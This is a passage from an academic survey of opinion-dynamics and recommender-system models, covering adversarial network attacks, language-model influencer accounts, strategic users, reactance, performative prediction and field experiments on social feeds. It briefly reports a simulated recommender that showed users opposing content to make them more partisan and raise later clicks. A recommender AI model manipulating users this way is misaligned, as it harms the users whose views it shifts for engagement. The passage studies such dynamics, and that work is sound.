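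Some influencers want division rather than a particular opinion. Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, cite the US indictment of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which described a strategic goal of sowing discord. In their model, everyone starts with an opinion of 0. An adversary then changes these initial opinions, keeping the sum of their squares within a budget $R^2$, and the network averages them by the same rule Chitra and Musco used.

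The resulting disagreement cannot exceed $R^2/4$ in any network. In the previous table, the two camps' initial opinions of 1 and −1 use a budget of 2 per pair, so the limit is 0.5, which they reach when the weight between them is 0.5. Stronger links reduce disagreement by bringing people's opinions closer together. Opinions stay far apart when links are weaker, but measured disagreement still falls because the measure includes only differences between people who are in contact.

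For a general network, Gaitonde and colleagues break the initial opinions down into basic patterns, the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the links. Each pattern has a number $\lambda$, its eigenvalue, which is larger the more sharply the pattern divides neighbours from one another. If the adversary spends the whole budget on one pattern, the disagreement is

$$R^2\,\frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2},$$

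which is greatest at $\lambda = 1$. For the two camps, $\lambda = 2w$. The best attack therefore depends on how much people listen to one another. If they listen very little, the adversary does best to set neighbours against each other directly. If they listen a lot, such differences soon average out, and the adversary does better with opposite opinions in two parts of the network that have few links between them.

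If the adversary instead wants to maximise the sum of polarisation and disagreement, the most it can achieve is $R^2/(1+\lambda_2)$, where $\lambda_2$ is the smallest eigenvalue above zero. $\lambda_2$ is small when a few weak links hold the network together, so well-connected networks are the most robust. For a given total link weight, the most robust network links every pair of people equally. If the adversary only wants to move opinions away from 0, the best attack pushes everyone in the same direction, and the network's structure makes no difference.

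Gaitonde and colleagues then add a defender, who moves first and makes some people harder to influence, for instance by teaching them to recognise fake news. The defender has a fixed amount of protection to divide, which isn't enough to protect everyone fully. The adversary sees the result and chooses the most damaging attack. This is a Stackelberg game in which one side's loss is the other's gain. For many versions of the adversary's goal, the defender's problem is convex, so standard methods find the best defence efficiently. However, the defender needs to know the whole network and what the adversary wants.

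They also separate the network in which opinions form from the one in which disagreement matters. People may form their views online, among strangers, and then argue with neighbours and colleagues. A mismatch between the two networks usually helps the adversary, because the conversations that shape opinions no longer bring neighbours and colleagues closer to agreement. For some networks, though, a mismatch reduces the damage.

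The finding that good connections protect a network doesn't hold in every model. In the voter model, people hold one of two opinions and copy a randomly chosen neighbour. In *Adversarial attacks on voter model dynamics in complex networks* (2021), an adversary makes tiny changes to the weights of links, and larger and denser networks are more vulnerable. The results probably differ because the adversaries face different limits. Gaitonde and colleagues give the adversary a fixed total budget. An adversary who can alter every link slightly can make more changes in a dense network, and many imperceptible changes can add up to a noticeable bias in one direction.

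*Opinion Control under Adversarial Network Perturbation* (2023) combines the two sides of this literature in another Stackelberg game, in which one player tries to control the sum of people's opinions while an adversary alters the network. The paper reports simulations of its algorithm on real social networks.

### Language models as influencers

In all these models, a strategic agent's message is a number. DeBuse and Warnick (2024), in *A Study of Three Influencer Archetypes for the Control of Opinion Spread*, use a language model to turn that number into a post. The controller uses a formula to calculate which opinion the automated account should express. DeBuse and Warnick also use generative AI to estimate the opinion that a piece of content expresses. In control terms, the language model serves as both sensor and actuator.

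DeBuse and Warnick compare three kinds of influencer in a simulated network of 50 people with opinions on three topics. People in the network tend to connect with others like themselves and drop those who differ. A stubborn influencer always states the same opinion. A popular influencer has no opinion of its own and states a weighted average of its neighbours' views. One setting determines whether it is a "people pleaser", which favours the most common views, or a "popularizer", which favours fringe views. In the simulations, people pleasers strengthened already dominant views.

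The strategic influencer tries to draw its neighbours towards a goal by stating an opinion close enough to theirs to influence them. This opinion is a weighted average of the neighbours' opinions and the goal, with more weight on neighbours further from the goal and a small weight on the goal itself. The method can influence people who disagree strongly, but it can also move those who nearly agree away from the goal. Suppose the goal is 0 and the neighbours are at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The weights are then 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 for the neighbours and 0.2 for the goal, so the stated opinion is 0.64. This is close enough to the person at 0.9 to draw them towards the goal, but it draws the person at 0.2 away from it. A setting that puts still more weight on distant neighbours raises the stated opinion to 0.76.

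DeBuse and Warnick leave proofs of stability and convergence to later work, because the random, changing network makes their model hard to analyse. They argue that language models have made automated opinion control easy to deploy at scale, whether to break up echo chambers or to manipulate people, and that this calls for serious ethical debate. Their simulated people respond to the numerical opinion, not the wording of the posts, so the simulations can't show how much the language model itself adds to an influencer's power.

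## What the models assume about how people adapt

The audiences in the previous section took every message as sincere, even when a strategic agent had chosen it to sway them. Real people often notice attempts to influence them, and some then respond differently. People can also change how they respond because they expect influence or have learned from earlier attempts. This capacity, called human adaptivity, can weaken or strengthen a controller's influence.

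### Changing an opinion and changing the rule

In the model by Rossi and colleagues, a reader's opinion can rise from 0.30 to 0.60, but her stubbornness and the weight she gives to articles stay constant. If she decided that the feed was slanted and started to discount it, she would change the rule that produces her opinions.

A modeller could give that weight its own equation, and the larger model would again have a fixed rule. So the practical test is whether a rule estimated under one controller still holds under another. If it doesn't, the model has to include the reason it changes.

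To support averaging, Rossi and colleagues cite experiments in which people's opinions were closer together after a discussion than before. These experiments are evidence that people move towards the opinions they hear, but not that they keep moving by the same fraction once an algorithm chooses what they hear.

The table covers five models from earlier sections: those of Rossi and colleagues, Sprenger and colleagues, Mariano and Frasca, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, and Schüepp and colleagues.

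| Assumption | Models that make it | Conclusion that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility is fixed | All five | Where a reader settles, and how far a feed can move a network |
| People are unaware of the controller | All five | A controller tuned on past data still works after deployment |
| Clicks reveal opinions | Rossi, Sprenger, Chandrasekaran | A feed can locate its users without asking them |
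| Opinions settle between updates | Chandrasekaran | The controller correctly estimates who influences whom |
| Nobody leaves | All five | Accepting a worse match now can pay off later |
| Creators are passive | All except Schüepp | Personalisation moves a moderate reader outwards when only extreme articles exist |

### A reader who becomes wary

The reader in the single-user model starts at 0.30 and gives a weight of 0.15 each to her initial opinion and to the article on show. She settles at 0.60 or −0.30. Suppose she becomes wary and moves 0.10 of weight from articles to her initial opinion, so that $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.05$. The same formula now gives

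$$m_{\pm} = \frac{0.25 \times 0.30 \pm 0.05 \times 0.9}{0.30} = 0.40 \text{ or } 0.10.$$

The lower value would require the opposing stance to stay ahead in the feed's count, but a reader at 0.10 clicks on supportive articles more often. The negative outcome therefore disappears, and she always ends up at 0.40. A reader who instead comes to trust the feed might move the same amount of weight the other way.

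| Reader | $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | Long-run opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Original | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 or −0.30 | 0.77 or 0.635 |
| Trusting | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.80 or −0.70 | 0.86 or 0.815 |

A trusting reader clicks more than a wary one, whichever side she ends up on, so a platform that maximises clicks benefits from cultivating trust whether or not it deserves that trust.

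It also matters when the reader changes her rule, because the feed still counts the clicks she made before the change. Suppose she sees 1,000 articles while her opinion is around −0.30 before she becomes wary. Her opinion then rises to about 0.10, where she clicks on 55% of supportive articles and 45% of opposing ones. But the feed's lifetime click ratios are still higher for the opposing stance, at 65% to 35%. Her opinion can move on to 0.40 only after the ratios cross, which takes roughly 3,000 more articles. A feed that discarded old clicks would correct itself sooner.

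### Clicking to train the feed

People can also adapt by changing what they reveal. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether people behave differently when they think an algorithm is learning from them (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*). The 657 people in the analysis each had two five-minute listening sessions. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs, so their behaviour couldn't affect what played next.

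Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. A third group received no such information. The first group rated an average of 11.7 songs and the second 6.4. Separately, the researchers had promised half of all participants personalised recommendations at the end. These participants rated 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds.

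Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues counter that people in the listening-time group rated about three fewer songs than those who received no information, although the group's instructions didn't mention ratings. The effect of promising recommendations is harder to interpret, because those participants also expected to give feedback on the recommended songs, which may have made them more attentive in general.

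About 47% of participants, when asked about the platforms they use, clearly described adapting their behaviour to shape later recommendations. One had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to get more punk. The percentage is imprecise, though. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the standard deviation was 19 percentage points.

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) surveyed 100 American TikTok users and found that nearly 60% took steps to curate their feeds. About 30% said they would watch different things in a private mode that didn't affect their recommendations. The respondents were workers on a crowdsourcing site and were older than typical TikTok users.

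*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), by contrast, predicts that users will behave mostly non-strategically and that any strategic behaviour will be relatively limited. The surveys don't settle the disagreement, because someone who trains a feed once a month could give the same answer as someone who does it all day.

A few strategic clicks can mislead a controller that infers opinions from click rates. Fay, from the section on learning controllers, has an opinion of 0.2 and clicks on 54 of every 100 items at stance 0.4. If she clicks on five more of the 100 to get similar items in the future, the controller estimates her opinion at $(2 \times 0.59 - 1)/0.4 = 0.45$. The estimate can also be wrong when users aren't strategic, because other factors influence clicks. De Pasquale and colleagues list position bias, the extra attention people give to items at the top of a ranking, and conformity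 bias, in which public opinion influences people's responses.

In the single-user model, strategic clicking can increase or reduce the feed's effect. A reader who clicks on every supportive article and no opposing ones always gets a feed that favours supportive articles. Her opinion can no longer end up on the wrong side, but it is certain to settle at 0.60. Her click rate is 0.95, which looks like a success for the platform even if she enjoys the articles no more than before. A reader who clicks on everything gives both stances the same perfect click rate, so the feed picks between them with equal probability and her opinion settles around 0.15.

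Strategic users may also have to give up content they like. Haupt and colleagues model a platform that first tries out different kinds of content on a user and then decides which group she belongs to. For example, a member of a minority might enjoy mainstream videos and her own group's videos equally. Watching the mainstream ones during the trial is worth 0.33 to her, but it creates a 20% chance that the platform will see her watch a mainstream video and nothing from her group, and classify her with the majority. The later recommendations are worth 2 to her, so she expects to lose 0.41 from this risk. That is more than the 0.33 she would gain, so she skips mainstream videos she would have enjoyed.

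Haupt and colleagues also conclude that minority users in their example watch videos from their own category that they dislike. This doesn't follow from the policy they specify, because the platform already recommends minority content to anyone who has watched nothing from the other categories. A user who skips those categories gains nothing by watching more of her own. Some survey respondents do report doing this, which suggests they believe the platform works differently. Haupt and colleagues propose an automatic private mode in which the platform commits to ignoring mainstream viewing, so that nobody has to avoid mainstream videos.

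Users sometimes act for other people's benefit as well. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies collective resistance to a recommender that suppresses certain content. It cites evidence that some users believe algorithms suppress marginalised people's posts and try to counteract this.

### Reactance

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel a threat to their freedom become motivated to restore it, a response he called reactance. One way to restore it is to move away from the position someone is pushing. A simple model gives the item a negative weight:

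$$x(t+1) = 0.6\,x(0) + 0.5\,x(t) - 0.1\,u(t).$$

The weights still sum to 1, but this person settles at $x(0) + 0.2\,(x(0)-u)$, which is further from the item than where she started. If she starts at 0.5, a constant stance of 1 moves her to 0.4 and a stance of 0 moves her to 0.6. If she starts at 0.9, a stance of 0 moves her to 1.08, which is above the maximum of 1. Sprenger and colleagues' guarantee that opinions stay between 0 and 1 and their bounds on what a feed can achieve both require non-negative weights.

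A controller designed for people who move towards its messages fails when they show reactance and move away instead. A controller that learns this response can show people the opposite of the target opinion. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender did something similar when it showed users the opposing side early on, to make them more partisan and get more clicks later.

An intervention can backfire for reasons other than reactance. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave higher ranking scores to videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to go to bed. In a randomised experiment, this raised late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign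 ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to what the recommender learned, although users rebelling against the advice would produce the same result. Before the campaign, the recommender had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that they liked them. The reminders supplied that evidence, and the feed went on recommending related content. The researchers found this change in the platform's logs. Users may also have developed a taste for celebrity videos or a habit of staying up, which would help the increase last, so its persistence alone doesn't show that the recommender caused it.

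In this case, an adaptive controller was responding to an input its own platform had added. Anyone using a model in which people adapt but the controller is fixed would wrongly look for the cause in people's behavior.

### Leaving the platform

People who dislike what a feed does can leave, which gives them some power over it. How much power depends on what the platform optimises.

Dora and Emil are the two users who share a feed. Dora's opinion starts at 0.8, and Emil's stays at 0. The planning controller first shows an item at 0.266, while the greedy one shows an item at 0.400. If Dora leaves whenever an item is more than 0.45 from her opinion, she stays with the greedy feed but immediately leaves the planned one. With only Emil left, the planner shows him items at 0, and its loss stays at zero.

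Sprenger and colleagues' loss counts only the mismatch of the users in the sum, so driving Dora away would count as a success. A platform with this objective would benefit from losing everyone who is hard to please. To prevent that, the objective also has to include a value for keeping each user.

If such a value is added and the planner knows Dora's limit, it can keep her. It first shows her an item at 0.35, then returns to its usual rule. After two items her opinion is 0.43, compared with 0.41 if she had no limit. The threat of exit slows the controller slightly but hardly changes where her opinion ends up. The threat would protect her better if she judged the feed by how far it had moved her since she joined, but she might not notice a gradual change.

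### Creators who follow their audiences

A feed can show only what creators make, and most of the models treat that content as fixed. In Schüepp and colleagues' model, creators instead update their positions by combining their initial position, their current one and the opinions of the users who consume their content.

Creators who adapt to their audiences can push camps further apart. In the earlier example with creators at 0.3 and 0.7 and users at 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, each user moves a fifth of the way towards the nearer creator each round. If the creators never change, the two camps settle at 0.30 and 0.70. If each creator instead moves halfway towards their audience's average after every round, the camps settle at 0.27 and 0.73. The users at 0.1 and 0.9 pull their creators outwards, and the users who started at 0.4 and 0.6 follow those creators.

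The opposite happens when creators start out more extreme than their audiences. Suppose the supportive articles in the Rossi model come from one creator whose readers all resemble the reader at 0.30. If the creator's stance stays at 1 and the feed shows nothing else, the reader settles at 0.65. If the creator gradually adopts the readers' average opinion, the reader ends up back at 0.30, the only stable point.

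That creator copies the audience, but a creator who wants clicks may not. Under the extremity rule, readers on the supportive side click most on an article at stance 1, so a click-seeking creator would stay there. De Pasquale and colleagues say creators shift towards formats and topics known to get high engagement, for instance because the material is emotionally charged. Creators who adapt may therefore make a feed more moderate or more extreme, depending on what attracts their audience.

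The evidence that satisfying users produces clusters is also limited. Schüepp and colleagues prove that a greedy recommender locks users into fixed groups, but the proof assumes that creators never change and that users hear from nobody else. Their results for adapting creators and connected users come from simulations. In one simulation of 600 users and 50 creators, recommendations based on contacts up to three links away gave the best balance between satisfaction and clustering. Satisfaction stayed high, and there was much less clustering than with the greedy recommender.

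Their model also fixes how each user divides her attention between friends and the feed. They prove that more influence from the social network means less from recommended content, but this follows directly from their assumption that the two shares add up to a constant. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether real users pay less attention to recommendations when they see more of their friends.

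### Sensitivity that changes with the situation

People may also respond more strongly at some times than at others. In a simplified version of the nonlinear models mentioned earlier, an opinion $x$ has the rate of change

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \tanh(a x),$$

where $a$ measures how strongly people reinforce the view they already hold. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1. At $a = 0.9$, any opinion returns to zero. At $a = 1.1$, an opinion slightly above zero grows until it settles at 0.50, and at $a = 1.5$ it settles at 0.86. A modest increase in sensitivity therefore turns a population that recovers from disturbances into one that amplifies them.

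Naomi Leonard and colleagues used a model with this kind of threshold in 2021 to study why Republican politicians in the United States had moved further from the centre than Democratic ones. In the model, politicians' positions reinforce themselves, and shifts in public opinion feed that reinforcement. Small differences in how often and how far the public moves left or right can then push one party past the threshold first. They concluded that Republicans appeared to have crossed the threshold and that Democrats were approaching it.

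Relying on observations from below the threshold is dangerous for a controller, because they are little help in predicting what happens above it. A platform that measured people's responses at $a = 0.9$ would find that the effects of its items faded. If a crisis then raised $a$ to 1.1, a small push from the same items could decide which side people ended up on. Sensitivity can also fall, and people then forget an earlier push whose effect would otherwise have lasted.

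### People as controllers

In the models so far, the platform or the campaigner is the controller and people are the plant. William Powers reversed this in his 1973 perceptual control theory. In his account, people act to keep what they perceive close to their own goals, so they treat outside influence as a disturbance and counteract it.

Suppose Hana wants her news to have an average stance of 0.30. She gets half of it from a feed and finds the other half herself. If the feed's articles average 0.90, she looks for articles that average −0.30, which brings the overall average back to 0.30. If the feed's average moves to 0, she looks for articles that average 0.60. The feed changes what she searches for but has no lasting effect on the average stance of what she reads.

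She can resist the feed only up to a point. If it supplies 80% of her news at an average of 0.90, she would need the rest to average −2.1, but the best she can do is read only articles at −1, which leaves her overall average at 0.52.

The feed can also infer the wrong opinion from her searches. When she controls half her news, searches averaging −0.30 make her look like an opponent of the proposal. If the feed responded with articles averaging −0.90, she would search for the most supportive articles she could find. She would then look like a strong supporter, and the feed would switch back. Each controller corrects for the other, which produces unintended swings.

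Identity control theory, which the sociologist Peter Burke and colleagues developed, applies feedback control to people's sense of who they are. A person compares how others seem to see her with a standard for her identity, such as being fair-minded, and acts to close any gap. If she repeatedly fails, the standard slowly changes.

This slow change means that an outside influence can eventually shift a person's goal. If Hana's feed supplies 80% of her news and her goal moves a tenth of the way towards the actual average each month, her goal rises from 0.30 to 0.40 in about six months. Researchers would see her resist the feed as hard as she could in a short study, but adopt its position in a longer one.

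### Forecasts that change what they predict

People can react to a prediction as well as to a recommendation. Suppose a candidate would get 48% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Publishing one may create a bandwagon, which attracts voters to the candidate who is ahead, or an underdog effect, which attracts them to the one behind. If $P$ is the published forecast and $V$ the resulting vote, a mild bandwagon might follow

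$$V = 0.48 + 0.3\,(P - 0.5).$$

If a pollster publishes a forecast of 48%, the candidate now gets 47.4%, so the forecast is wrong. A forecast of about 47.1% would be right, because publishing it leads to a vote of about 47.1%.

Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an accurate forecast exists whenever the vote responds continuously to the forecast. A candidate's share of the vote must lie between 0 and 1, so a forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low. If the share responds to the forecast without jumps, some forecast from 0 to 1 must equal the share it produces, which makes it a fixed point. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made a similar argument about economic forecasts in the same year.

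The proof requires that the vote share not jump as the forecast changes. If supporters stay at home whenever the forecast is above 50%, the candidate might get 48% after such a forecast and 52% after any other, so no published forecast could be correct.

There may also be several accurate forecasts. With a strong bandwagon, the vote might follow $0.5 + 2(P-0.5)$, limited to between 30% and 70%. Forecasts of 30%, 50% and 70% are all self-fulfilling. A pollster who cares only about accuracy could publish any of them, and the choice would decide the election. A forecast that proves accurate may therefore still have influenced the vote.

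In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised economists for predicting the effects of new policies from estimates of how people behaved under past ones. He argued that people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect, so the estimates may change when the policy does. The same objection applies to the weights in an opinion model when a platform changes its feed.

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, work out what this means for a platform that learns from its users. In their game, the platform commits to an algorithm, the user chooses how to behave with full knowledge of it, and the platform updates its beliefs from the behaviour it observes. While the algorithm stays the same, strategic users whose interests are close enough to the platform's can help it by giving it cues it would otherwise miss. But data collected under one algorithm don't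 reliably predict behaviour under another. Giving the platform a richer set of user models to choose from normally improves predictions, but here it can reduce the platform's payoff.

Platforms may try to escape this by switching to a signal that users don't yet manipulate, such as scrolling speed, but users may start to manipulate that too once they find out. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry propose algorithms that give users no reason to strategise and guarantee them a minimum benefit. They also suggest offering a choice of algorithms and ways to give feedback. In the single-user model, however, making a reader less wary also made her opinion easier to shift, so encouraging honest clicks does not necessarily protect users from influence.

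Machine-learning researchers study such reactions under the name performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. They distinguished two kinds of solution. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data doesn't change it. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own use produces.

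In Dora and Emil's feed, the greedy controller's long-run item is stable because it is the best item for the opinions it has produced. The planner's item is optimal, and it achieves a lower loss because the planner deliberately changes Dora's opinion.

Retraining doesn't always reach a stable solution. Under the mild bandwagon effect, a pollster who publishes each result as the next forecast would get 48%, 47.4% and 47.2%, approaching 47.1%. With a strong underdog effect, $V = 0.48 - 1.5(P-0.5)$, the same procedure gives 48%, 51%, 46.5% and 53.3%. An accurate forecast exists at 49.2%, but each correction overshoots it by more than the last.

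### When a fixed rule is enough

People adapt in many ways, but modellers use fixed weights partly because they make the models easier to solve. Rossi and colleagues' formula shows how a reader's long-run opinion depends on her stubbornness, the weight she gives to articles and the amount of exploration. A model in which wariness, trust and clicking strategies all change would need many more parameters, which researchers would have to estimate or guess.

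Fixed rules can also be accurate over short periods. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a viewer whose attention span halves at each step and then rises by the quality of the video. Her watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. At a constant quality of 1, her attention span is 2 and her watch time is 2. If quality rises to 2, her watch time immediately becomes 4, as a model with a fixed attention span would predict. But her attention span then grows to 4 and her watch time to 8, so a brief trial would miss half of the final watch time.

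A third use of fixed rules is to find worst cases. If the reader at 0.30 never gives an article more weight than her initial opinion, her opinion will stay between −0.35 and 0.65 whatever the feed shows, however her weights otherwise change from day to day. This is because each update can pull her at most halfway from 0.30 to an article at −1 or 1. Sprenger and colleagues suggest using their bounds in a similar way, to judge how open a network is to manipulation and perhaps redesign it to reduce the risk.

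Such a bound holds for a reader who becomes more wary, but not for the trusting reader in the earlier table, who settles at 0.80 or −0.70. It also fails under reactance, which gives articles a negative weight. So calling a fixed model conservative requires evidence about which way people adapt, as well as how susceptible they are today.

Dean and colleagues argue for modelling how people and AI systems shape each other. Like De Pasquale and colleagues, they object that standard recommender design leaves out the system's effect on its users, and they add that it also treats the available content as fixed. They find that existing work mostly models viewers and creators separately.

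Simple models can still be useful. Dean and colleagues recommend mathematical simplicity for anticipating effects on society, because it helps to isolate the main causes. A simulation needs a complete rule for how users respond, and monitoring requires quantities that researchers can measure. Dean and colleagues also warn that interventions based on exact formulas can fail if the formulas are wrong. Their definition of a model of mutual influence requires the system's output to change something internal to the user. This need not be her susceptibility, so the definition includes the Rossi model. A model can therefore meet the definition without allowing for wariness.

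Modellers can reasonably assume that people respond according to a fixed rule when predicting the next few days under the current feed, or when calculating a bound that allows for adaptation in both directions. To use the same rule to predict what will happen after years of exposure, or under a feed that people have never used, they need evidence that people's responses will stay the same.

Dean and colleagues point out that finding a model wrong is useful because researchers learn which part to revise. In the single-reader example, researchers could estimate the weight on articles under the old feed and again under the new one. If the estimate fell from 0.15 to 0.05, that would rule out a fixed weight, and the old model would overstate her long-run opinion by 0.20 even if she ends up on her own side.

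## Testing the models against experiments on people

To estimate how much weight people give to a feed, researchers have to change what some of them see and measure how far their opinions move. They need to pick those people at random, because readers who see more articles supporting a proposal usually supported it to begin with.

### Turning an experiment into a parameter

In the single-user model, a reader's long-run opinion is a weighted average of her initial opinion and the average stance she sees. If a platform raises that average stance by $\Delta$ and keeps it there, her opinion eventually rises by

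$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{\alpha+\gamma}.$$

Suppose an experiment raises the average stance by 0.4 and opinion moves by at most 0.02. The ratio $\gamma/(\alpha+\gamma)$ is then at most 0.02/0.4 = 0.05. For the reader in the worked case, with $\alpha=\gamma=0.15$, the ratio is 0.5, and the same change would move her opinion by 0.20.

In the worked case, a feed could settle on either side of the issue for anyone whose initial opinion was within 0.9 of neutral. A ratio of 0.05 would shrink that range to within about 0.05 of neutral, so nearly everyone would get a feed on their own side of the issue, which would hardly change their opinion.

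This calculation assumes that opinions have settled by the time researchers measure them. After $n$ articles, the shift has reached only a share $1-\beta^n$ of its final size. A reader with $\alpha=\gamma=0.01$ and $\beta=0.98$ moves by 0.019 after five articles, which is within the limit of 0.02, but she moves by 0.20 in the long run. A short experiment can therefore put an upper limit on how fast a feed moves people, but not on the final size of the shift.

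The calculation also works only if articles and opinions are on the same scale. If coders rate the change in the feed as 0.4 but readers experience it as 0.2, the limit on the ratio is 0.10 instead of 0.05. The calculation also assumes that participants saw what the researchers assigned, that they all give the feed the same weight, and that taking part in the study didn't change that weight.

### Laboratory tests of the Friedkin-Johnsen model

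A network has many more weights to estimate, and one measurement before a discussion and one after it can't separate them. In the Friedkin-Johnsen example, Ana's first step took her from 0.1 to 0.175. That fits the original description, in which she has a stubbornness of 0.5 and listens equally to herself and Ben. It fits just as well if she has no stubbornness and gives Ben a quarter of her attention. The predictions first differ at the next step, when she moves to 0.206 if she is stubborn and to 0.244 if she isn't.

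In their laboratory work, Friedkin and Johnsen dealt with this by setting each person's stubbornness equal to the weight they gave themselves in the matrix of influence weights. Proskurnikov and Tempo call this the coupling condition. Only the first explanation of Ana's move would meet it, because there she gives herself a weight of 0.5 and has a stubbornness of 0.5. *Gossips and Prejudices* (2013) describes one of the experiments, from 1999. Participants considered an issue, such as one about sports, surgery or school, and formed initial opinions on a scale such as 1 to 100. The researchers then compared these with the group's final opinions.

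In one group of four, the stubbornness values were 0.220, 0.215, 1 and 0.286, so the third person never moved. Through direct and indirect influence, that person's initial opinion made up 54.9% of the second person's final opinion. The model predicts that if the third person had started ten points higher, the second would have finished about 5.5 points higher.

Proskurnikov and Tempo report that experiments have validated the model in small and medium-sized groups. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a stronger claim, made in 2017 by Friedkin and Francesco Bullo, that no other opinion model had gone through a consistent series of experiments on people. Friedkin helped to create the model, but the claim also suggests how little its rivals have been tested. In *Opinion Formation by Social Influence* (2015), Chacoma and Zanette complained that most opinion models lacked empirical grounding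 and were "mere metaphors". They measured how much other people's influence changed the answers that 85 people gave to 20 questions.

A group that ends close to agreement is a weak test, because several models can predict agreement. A case in which their predictions differ is more useful, and *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* suggests one. Suppose you think that none of the jelly beans in a jar are red, and five other people say that all of them are. If you weight all six opinions equally, the models predict the following for your next estimate.

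| Rule | Your next estimate |
|---|---|
| DeGroot | 83% |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, stubbornness 0.5 | 42% |
| Bounded confidence, with a range below 100 points | 0% |
| Conformity to the most popular opinion | 100% |

According to the paper, many empirical studies have found that people abandon their own opinion when others' opinions are very different, which bounded confidence can't explain. But a question about jelly beans has a correct answer, and agreement among five people is good evidence for it. People may be less willing to give up a political opinion, because agreement is weaker evidence when a question has no clear correct answer.

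Laboratory groups are also small enough for researchers to study every relationship. On a platform, they would have to infer the influence weights from records of opinions. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) relies on sparsity, the assumption that each person listens to only a few others. This greatly reduces the number of weights to estimate, but researchers still need to observe opinions more than twice.

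These tests support the idea that people in a discussion average what they hear and stay attached to their initial views, but none of them included a recommender. Sprenger and colleagues also treat a feed as one more member of the group, an assumption that needs evidence from feeds.

### Experiments that change the feed

The best-known feed experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. The change substantially altered the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation (summarised in Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*).

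For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that imitated YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 participants. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each subsequent video from four recommendations, watching up to five in all. For some participants, three of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched, while for others the recommendations were split evenly. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

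The researchers measured attitudes on an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and had enough participants to reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. They found only two effects, both in the third experiment. Slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and they moved moderates by 0.05 if the moderates had started with a conservative video.

The recommendations changed what people watched much less than the contrast between three-to-one and two-to-two suggests, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem against a weight as large as the one in the worked case. Among conservatives, the slanted version lowered the share of liberal videos they chose by 12 percentage points. If liberal videos have a stance of −1 and conservative ones +1, that raises the average stance by 0.24. Over four chosen videos, the worked reader would move by about 0.03 to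 0.05 on the researchers' index, depending on whether the extra conservative videos came early or were spread evenly. In the first experiment, the 95% confidence interval for conservatives reached up to 0.04, so it doesn't clearly exclude even this impressionable reader. The experiment provides hardly any limit for a reader whose views change more slowly.

Liu and colleagues did find an effect of the videos themselves. With slanted recommendations, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos instead of choosing them. Moderates again responded to the side the videos took, but it made no difference whether the videos grew more extreme. This result bears on models such as Rossi and colleagues', in which extreme articles shift opinions more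 than moderate ones.

A much narrower change to feeds on X, formerly Twitter, measurably affected how people felt about the opposing party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, studied 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and moved them up in some people's feeds and down in others'. Northeastern University reports that, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw more of these posts felt on average about two points colder towards the opposing party, and people who saw fewer felt about two points warmer.

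A change of two points in ten days could be important if the effect accumulated, but the experiment can't establish whether it would. The result also doesn't provide a value for $\gamma$. In most of these models, an opinion is a position on an issue, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed the hostility of posts and measured feelings about a party, so a model of their experiment would need at least one more variable.

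### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed. The researchers paid US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the study.

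Switching the algorithm on made people more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy priorities and views on current events. For instance, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The estimated effect of switching the algorithm off was 0.02 standard deviations, which wasn't distinguishable from zero. Neither change affected party identification or feelings about the parties.

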